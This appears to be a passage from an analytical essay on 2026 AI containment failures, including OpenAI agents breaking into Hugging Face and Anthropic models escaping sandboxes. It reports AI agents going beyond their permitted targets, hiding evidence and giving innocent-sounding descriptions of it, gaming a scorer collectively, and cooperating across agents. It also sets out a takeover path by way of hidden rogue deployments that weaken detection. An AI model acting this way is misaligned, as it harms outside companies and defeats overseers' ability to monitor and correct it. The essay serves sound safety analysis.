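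Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives some reason to take this seriously. It describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something that was off limits, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. Someone who read only the model's words would have seen nothing wrong, but a tool that translates its internal activity into English labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic stressed that such behaviour was extremely rare, and it warns that tools of this kind can make things up.

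Nobody outside OpenAI could make the same check on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues read its written reasoning but could not run the model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore some evidence, but weaker than it appears in the top row of the table.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

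An observation is more useful if it helps distinguish between the explanations. A system with an innocent false belief should stop when it sees that the belief is false, whereas a reckless system may carry on until it can't ignore the truth.

Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 incident from just before the model committed to publishing its malicious package. In the unedited replays, the model said that its target might be real about 11% of the time. When researchers added signs that the target was real, that rose to 88%. Yet the model went outside its boundary about 45% of the time in both conditions.

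Suppose this result has a 70% chance if the model is reckless and a 5% chance if it is innocently mistaken. The likelihood ratio is then 14, which raises the odds in the earlier example that the model is reckless rather than mistaken from about 7 to 1 to about 100 to 1. One well-chosen experiment can therefore be much more informative than the escape that prompted it.

Other replays fit less well with the idea that the model generally resists human control. When the model was told in a line of text that it was on the real internet, it always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The model seems more likely to have been absorbed in its task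 than opposed to human control, but this evidence isn't conclusive, because a resistant system might also stop if it suspected a trap.

The explanation also differs from model to model. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, so further evidence of this made no difference. But a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's site from 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Its mistake was therefore mainly about permission, though it was still careless, because it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays.

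The worked example also assumes that only one of the explanations can be true, but more than one may be. A day after Anthropic's first account, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* suggested that Claude had been rationalising, which Anthropic later concluded too. It also suggested that training may make models believe that their misconduct is acceptable. If so, the false belief comes from training, and correcting one test's instructions would not remove the cause.

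### A flawed test, a misaligned system or a rogue AI

The public argument about OpenAI's agents was partly about which of the four questions mattered. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport answers the question about the barrier. He notes that the test was designed to make models break into servers, and concludes that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". The computer scientist Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, also denies that the system was running amok.

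The test had serious flaws. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, which means many agents were accidentally given an impossible task. But agents were told to use only one specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used another, so an agent that broke into Hugging Face was not simply following instructions.

Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a bad test isn't enough to cause an attack. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI case, none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. These aren't OpenAI's models, and the simulation deliberately made the hacking easy, but the result supports the view that training affects whether a model takes such an opportunity.

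In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the system misaligned, though he accepts that the agents were taking a hacking test with some of their usual safeguards off and that OpenAI may have set up the test badly. He thinks "it was only doing what it was told" is a poor defence because people have long expected misalignment to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world to do so. He argues that training systems to complete long tasks gives them goals based on success at those tasks, and that these agents pursued success in a way their developers never intended. OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

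Some people suspected marketing, and an expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* notes that AI companies have every incentive to show that their models are extraordinarily capable and that the companies take the risks seriously. That incentive is a reason to check OpenAI's account against other evidence, but it can't explain away the attack, because Hugging Face detected and announced it before knowing who was responsible.

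Alexander also reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By this standard, OpenAI's agents only misbehaved, because they reached other companies' computers but the models themselves kept running on OpenAI's servers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) agrees about where the models were running but still calls the incident an early example of an AI that has "gone rogue". It adds that somebody could have unplugged the right computers. That option distinguishes the incident from one in which a system has copied itself elsewhere, but it helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended.

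Hammond's distinction is useful because it separates incidents the developer can end from those it can't, but it combines two conditions that may not occur together. A system could evade its developer's control for months without leaving the developer's servers, and "misbehaving" would understate that. OpenAI's agents moved toward this when they gained administrator control of a research cluster.

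### What the record leaves out

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to a short period and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. A reader in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was far too small and that its terms left out the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The complaint is fair, since the excluded questions would show the most about the agents' disposition.

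OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased some of the others. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but they stand by the findings.

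A less familiar problem is that AI did much of the investigating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check in six days. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Even an honest analyst with this bias would miss some concealment. This moves the conclusion towards the lower rows of the table above.

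The known incidents also don't show how many others there have been. Alexander asks whether OpenAI came forward partly because law enforcement was already investigating, and how many similar events nobody has heard about. Anthropic says the organisations affected by its first three incidents had not detected them, so people would probably never have learned of them if the company had not searched its own records.

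### One escape and a thousand clean runs

A single escape refutes the claim that a barrier always holds. Runs without an escape cannot prove the claim, however many there are; a barrier that fails once in a million uses, for example, will very probably survive a thousand tests. The escape refutes the claim only for the barrier as it was at the time, because a repaired barrier is a new one with its own unknown failure rate.

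Tests can still put a limit on that rate. If a barrier has a small probability *p* of failing on each run, its chance of surviving *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup>. This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this bound, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

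If exactly one of *n* runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate *p* comes from the chance of seeing at most one failure, which is about e<sup>−*np*</sup>(1 + *np*). This chance drops to 5% when *np* is about 4.7, so the upper bound is 4.7/*n*. The first failure disproves any claim that containment is perfect, but in a thousand runs it raises the bound only from 0.3% to 0.47%, a factor of 1.6.

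One failure is also weak evidence about how low the rate might be. The matching lower bound is about 0.05/*n*, or 0.005% in a thousand runs. The upper bound is more than ninety times as high, so the evidence may be consistent both with the escape being a freak accident and with it being a sign of routine failure.

These bounds depend on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** If a thousand runs come in batches of fifty that succeed or fail together, there are really only twenty trials. With no failures, the upper bound is then about 14%. OpenAI's 1,200 agents on one message board were nothing like 1,200 separate trials.
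- **The failure rate is constant.** An agent that learns from earlier attempts, or from other agents' notes, becomes more likely to get through.
- **Testers notice every failure.** If they notice only a quarter, the bound for a thousand apparently clean runs rises from 0.3% to 1.2%.
- **Testers choose the number of runs beforehand.** If they stop at the first failure, the 4.7/*n* formula no longer applies.
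- **Future use resembles the tests.** A low failure rate on ordinary tasks says little about tasks that an agent can't finish legitimately.

The failure rate calculated from Anthropic's figures depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In its first review, Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of the same test against the same company, so they are closer to three independent failures than to six. Anthropic later found a seventh run it had missed. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in its wider search gives a rate of about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. Most of those transcripts probably gave Claude neither an open connection nor a reason to attack anything, so the lower rate is not evidence that Anthropic's containers were 3,000 times safer.

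### Escapes that do no harm

People tend to judge an escape by the damage it does, and most of the known escapes in 2026 did little. Research on near misses suggests that this can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organisations fail to learn from such events because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this felt risk from the risk that people would calculate from the statistics. In one experiment, they gave two groups data about failures but gave only one group information about near misses, to study how it affected people's decisions.

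*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect.

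A harmless escape is only weak evidence that escapes are safe. Suppose a company considers two views equally likely, a pessimistic one that one escape in ten causes a catastrophe and an optimistic one that only one in a thousand does. It then has one escape, and nothing bad happens. The chance of that outcome was 90% on the pessimistic view and 99.9% on the optimistic one, so the probability of the pessimistic view falls only from 50% to 47%. But the company has also learned that its barrier can fail. If it raises its estimate of the yearly chance of an escape from 1% to 10%, its estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe rises more than ninefold.

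People can also overreact. In *Interpreting Near Misses*, Sandman notes that safety professionals treat near misses as warnings more readily than other people do, and names hindsight bias as part of the problem. After a serious accident, people look for the events that came before it, but they don't look back at the many near misses that no accident followed, so warnings can seem more reliable in retrospect than they were.

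When a containment failure does no harm, the reason matters. Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package belonged to security vendors, which deliberately install new packages in sandboxes to check them. The package repository's security systems removed it within an hour. The quick removal is evidence that the repository's defences work, and people can reasonably expect them to help again. But who installed the package during that hour was at least partly luck, since a hospital or a bank could have done so.

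Anthropic's research model is a similar case, because it stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 94% chance of stopping within 500. But if the reasoning that kept it going once kept it going every time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

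## Whether one failure shows where AI is heading

Even a complete explanation of one escape would not be enough to predict what the next one will look like. Predicting where AI is heading requires a trend across several comparable observations, a mechanism that will keep the trend going, and an assumption about how people will respond.

Two cases are too few to show how the number of agents involved in a failure will change. In a typical cheating case from early 2026, one agent edited a test so that it would pass, or opened an answer file that was off limits. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together. At least three forecasts for the next six months fit both cases. If the number rises by the same amount again, the next case will involve about 2,400 agents. If it rises by the same factor, the next case will involve about 1.44 million. If July was a fluke, the number will fall back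 to one.

More cases would help show where AI is heading, but they need to be ordered by when they happened rather than when they were disclosed. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, independent researchers showed in early September that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki and used it as a message board. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems. After another message board was discovered, Clark (2026) suggested in *Import AI 472* that agent escapes may be "the new normal". But the wiki edits dated from May and June, and the RubyGems attack came two months before the one on Hugging Face. Google's incident was in May, and Anthropic's earliest was in January. The escapes were spread over the first seven months of the year, and public reports of them multiplied in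 late summer, when more people were looking. Clark may still be right, since his reason is that more capable agents will find more ways to communicate, but the run of disclosures is poor evidence that escapes are becoming more frequent.

### More than halfway to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of OpenAI's agents, drew the most widely discussed trajectory from the incident. In a personal post in late August, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the ordinary cheating of six months earlier. She compared the incident with that cheating on the number of agents, how far they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their unintended goals were, and how much they deceived. These mostly measure what agents are inclined to do, and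 she also expected their abilities to keep improving very fast.

She argued that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she explains how this might grow into a takeover. The July agents had fixed budgets and could not start new agents, but agents with an employee's level of access could start ones that no human would know to look for. A hidden group of a hundred to ten thousand agents might use too little computing power for anyone to notice. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the group could recruit each one or tamper with its training. It could also weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile the company would hand more of its research to AI, until the hidden group in effect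 ran the company and controlled the development of later models. By then governments and armies might depend on those models too.

She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to carry out the first step of a takeover, the rogue deployment. In the interview she adds the condition that companies don't dramatically improve their security before then. Some readers took her to mean that the takeover itself was six months away, so she expanded the post on 30 August to clarify.

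Nobody has agreed on how to measure "halfway" to a takeover. Suppose a takeover takes six steps and the July incident completed three, which is halfway by number of steps. If each remaining step has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of a takeover is 12.5%. If each has a 5% chance, it is one in 8,000, and if each has a 95% chance, it is 86%. Cotra's account suggests that she thinks the later steps are fairly easy once agents have a foothold. Somebody who thinks that running a company in secret is far harder than breaking into one will consider the same incident a small part of a takeover. The incident provides almost no evidence about who is right, because the investigators saw no agent attempt the later steps.

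People disagree about what they are measuring. Rao describes a dispute between those who see an early machine civilisation and those who see an ordinary security failure, with poorly isolated software and exposed credentials. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, takes the second side and calls the explanation of the "swarm" relatively mundane. But a problem with a mundane explanation can still get worse.

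### What would keep the trend going

Training that rewards cheating is the best-supported mechanism. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers produced the version of Claude Opus 4.8 that attacked Hugging Face in simulations. They trained the model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that the company had flagged as easy to cheat in, and by the end it cheated in 40% of episodes. Anthropic considers this a plausible but pessimistic picture of training without its usual work on detecting such cheating. The mechanism will therefore last as long as companies train on tasks like these, and it should weaken if they stop. Cotra wants companies to remove such tasks from training entirely, because rewarding an agent for cheating in some tasks and punishing it in others may teach it mainly to avoid getting caught.

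Cooperation between agents could be another. Clark, in *Import AI 471*, worries that AI systems are better and faster than people at coordinating. If he is right, the danger could grow with the number of agents a company runs, even if no single agent becomes more capable. Some of the July agents did give up their own runs to help others. To learn how the scorer worked, they set a trap in their answer and then submitted it, which ended their run, so only the other agents could use what the trap revealed. Most of those who agreed to do this had little time left or believed they had already failed, which makes the sacrifice less impressive. The July agents were also mostly copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks. Whether agents with different jobs would cooperate as readily is an open question, and a very important one for companies that plan to run millions of them.

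The incident's relevance also depends on which systems the trend is supposed to describe. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, warned against concluding from the incident that current alignment methods don't work. In a post quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, though he isn't sure that such training would have prevented the attack. If he is right, the incident is mainly evidence about unfinished research models. His caution doesn't apply to every agent, because about one in twenty was a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

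The agents in July barely thought about people. Cotra finds this the most comforting feature of what happened, but it may not last, because she suspects it was an accident of what the agents had read. She thinks that if the paper describing the test had said humans would check the results, the agents would probably have worked as hard to fool humans as they did to fool the scorer. Researchers could test this by giving the same model a different paper, but OpenAI has shut the model down.

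### Cowen's reassurance and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen thought people were ignoring the good news about the attack. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), he writes that it came sooner and was more dramatic than he expected, which is a reason to worry more. But a Chinese model seemed to have done well as a defence, and as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, which are reasons to worry less. He calls the net effect "indeterminate".

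Scott Alexander rejects both reassurances. He says the Chinese model had not defended anything. Hugging Face used it to work out what had happened, and it did not identify the culprit. He also argues that the lack of harm is no reason to relax. He compares it to the first signs of three dangers that people had been warned about: an early cancer whose first symptom is a mild cough, a hurricane whose first cloud brings light rain, and an attack on Pearl Harbor whose first bomb hits an empty part of a ship. Cancers and hurricanes get worse, and in an air raid many more bombs follow.

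Cowen and Alexander start from different assumptions. Cowen's third point holds if the harm done by one escape is a fair sample of the harm that others will do. Alexander assumes that harm grows with capability, or that there will be many more chances for it. The mild first case may not help decide between them. Suppose someone finds three views equally likely: that escapes will stay harmless, that they will become dangerous as systems improve, and that they are dangerous already. On the first two views, an early escape has a 99% chance of doing no serious harm, and on the third a 50% chance. After one harmless escape, the probability that escapes are already dangerous falls from 33% to 20%. The other two views rise to 40% each and remain equally likely.

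Cowen is right that the absence of harm should reassure people who thought any escape would be a disaster. But most of the people he was answering had been saying for years that they expected the danger to come later, so the absence of harm should not reassure them.

Doctors know how cancers develop because they have seen millions of them, but nobody has watched AI escapes develop from mild to severe, which weakens Alexander's comparisons. He relies instead on two general facts, that hacking can do great harm and that AI has been improving steadily since 2017. The second is hard to dispute, but the first applies less well here, since human hackers do most of their damage by stealing money or demanding it, whereas these agents were trying to get information about a test. Defences will also improve, partly through the same AI. His conclusion seems more likely than the alternative, but he draws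 it mostly from a theory of where AI is going and only a little from the incident itself.

A series of escapes by increasingly capable systems would distinguish the two theories. 80,000 Hours notes that the incidents disclosed later also did no significant damage, but they don't form such a series because they involved systems of roughly the same generation.

### A measurement that improved

Researchers have measured other kinds of bad behaviour across successive models, and at least one result goes against the alarming forecasts. Platformer reports that Transluce, an independent evaluator, tested several generations of chatbots in conversations with simulated users in distress. GPT-4o encouraged users' delusions in 82% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 6%. Claude and Gemini models improved by similar amounts.

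Newer models therefore don't necessarily behave worse in every respect. But an improvement in one respect may not carry over to others, since GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Inferring general good conduct from Transluce's figures would be as wrong as extrapolating from July's jump to a takeover.

Even a fall in sandbox escapes would be hard to interpret if models suspected they were being tested, as some Claude models said they did in Anthropic's simulated hacking test. To use invented numbers, an older model might break out in 30% of scenarios and never suspect a test, while a newer one breaks out in only 2% but suspects a test in 95% of all scenarios.

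If suspicion makes no difference, the newer model's escape rate is 2% in all scenarios, and it has improved. But if it never escapes while suspicious, all its escapes come from the other 5% of scenarios, and its rate there is 2 / 5, or 40%, which is worse than the older model's. The test provides the least information about how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, which is what people want to know. Only 50 of 1,000 scenarios would be of this kind, and even if the model escaped in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate there would be about 6%.

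Suspicion of being tested could also raise the measured rate of bad behavior. In the real incidents, Claude models justified their attacks by reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. A model that reasons this way may behave worse when it suspects a test, in which case the measured rate would overstate the danger. Since nobody knows which effect is larger, awareness of testing makes a fall like this less informative but doesn't show that the fall isn't real.

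### Low risk for a reason that may not last

An AI system may pose little risk because it won't cause harm or because it can't, but only the first reason still holds as the system becomes more capable. Cotra thinks the July agents lacked the permissions to set up a rogue deployment during the period she studied, but that they probably would have set one up if one of them had found an easy way.

If, to use invented numbers, a model would attempt something catastrophic in 10% of the situations that allow it, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the risk per situation is one in 10,000. If the next model is just as inclined to try but succeeds one time in ten, the risk rises to one in 100. To bring the risk back to one in 10,000, the company would have to make attempts a hundred times rarer, and it might not be able to tell whether it had done so from tests that the model recognises as tests.

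The risk need not rise, because better safeguards could make up for models' greater ability. But those safeguards would have to prevent harm that models are now too weak to cause, and nobody knows how much time there is to develop them. Cotra, who works at METR, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers lack good upper bounds on what current systems can do. Models quickly solve the test tasks that are possible, and their failures on impossible ones usually reveal little. A company that relies on its models' weakness for safety may therefore not notice when they are no longer weak enough.

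### How responses change the path

Forecasts of this kind usually assume that companies will carry on as before, but after July some did not, at least for a while. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The 1,386 employees who signed it included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

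Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, thinks the letter's main purpose was to make public the companies' willingness to slow down. The letter doesn't slow anything down by itself. Each company expects that if it stops alone, its rivals will build the same systems anyway, so it would give up a great deal and achieve almost nothing. If every company would stop provided the others did, and all of them know this, a government rule could settle the matter within the United States. China would remain the harder problem, because each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. The letter encouraged the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and Alexander reckons it raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points.

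In September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow down, and Altman agreed. But one company might not achieve much alone. In the summer, Alexander guessed that removing any single company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%, and only if its staff and computing power then stood idle. He thought both would more likely move to its rivals, which might then go faster.

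But a pause can affect more than the speed of progress. Even a few weeks could matter a lot if a company's engineers use them to close an escape route that its next model would have found. Otherwise, the pause will matter very little.

Extra time also helps less once a system is hidden, so a pause is most useful before any system has escaped. If people had a constant 5% chance of discovering a rogue deployment each month, they would find it within a year 46% of the time and within two years 71% of the time. If the hidden agents improved their concealment enough to halve that chance every month, people would discover them only about 10% of the time, however long they waited. Cotra similarly says it isn't obvious that slower progress would get such a group caught.

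Some responses to a failure could make AI's path worse while appearing to improve it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training runs involve cheating, and the company's monitor catches 80 of them. If the company deletes those 80 and trains on the rest, the only cheating left in the training data is the kind the monitor misses. The next model may cheat as much as before, but the monitor will catch less of it. Cotra would rather companies fix the tasks that reward cheating and return to a version of the model from before the problem. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against monitors that read their reasoning, even though this leaves more bad behaviour visible. Cotra also objects to the pressure on companies to stop running hacking tests, because stopping would leave the models unchanged and remove a way to learn about them.

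### When a failure works as a warning

A warning shot is a limited failure that shows a larger danger while there is still time to respond. The July incident may have been one, but Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that it was not the first. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing on the report, but the hearing also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Few people outside the field noticed when Anthropic disclosed in April, deep inside a 244-page document, that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox and posted on public web pages.

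The essay suggests that July was different because it made a good story and because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. That probably explains part of the difference, but the events also differed in substance. Human attackers directed the Chinese and Mexican operations, while nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, and this time the victim was a named company that had publicly said it was attacked. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of how the attack was presented from the effect of the attack itself.

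Even a widely noticed warning can lead people to fix the wrong problem. In late August more than a hundred companies signed a non-binding pledge on defending against AI-driven cyberattacks, which treats the July incident as a hacking problem. According to TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the incident in mind. That bill treats it as a loss of control. Better defences at companies like Hugging Face would help against the next attack of the same kind, but would do little about agents hiding inside the company that developed them.

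The warning also depended on luck, since people learned of the agents because the agents attacked an outside company that noticed. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that investigators made some of their major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. He doubts they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now.

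Cotra thinks what happened in July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents were capable enough to do something alarming but too uninterested in people to hide it. More capable agents may pay more attention to the humans around them, tamper with the records that investigators rely on, and stop reasoning in readable English. Alexander argues that a real superintelligence would understand that warnings make people act and would try not to give any.

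This is plausible for a system that is already very good at hiding. It is less convincing for the systems that come before it, because an agent that tries to hide and does it badly also gives a warning, arguably a better one than what happened in July. Suppose that in each of three generations, a hundred groups of agents try to set up a rogue deployment, and that they stay hidden 10%, then 50%, then 90% of the time. People would discover 90 cases in the first generation, 50 in the second and 10 in the third. The early generations would give plenty of warning, but people might then mistake the falling number of discoveries for progress.

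A theory on which both a discovered escape and a year without one are bad signs needs a test that doesn't depend on what the agents choose to reveal. METR's researchers have made a start by trying to get staged misconduct past a company's monitors and measuring how much the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 95 of 100 staged attempts, a year with no discovered escapes would be fairly good evidence that there were none, at least among agents no better at hiding than the testers. If they caught only 20, it would be almost no evidence. If nobody has found a rogue deployment by February 2027, when Cotra's six months end, how much that counts against her forecast will depend on the monitors' actual catch rate.
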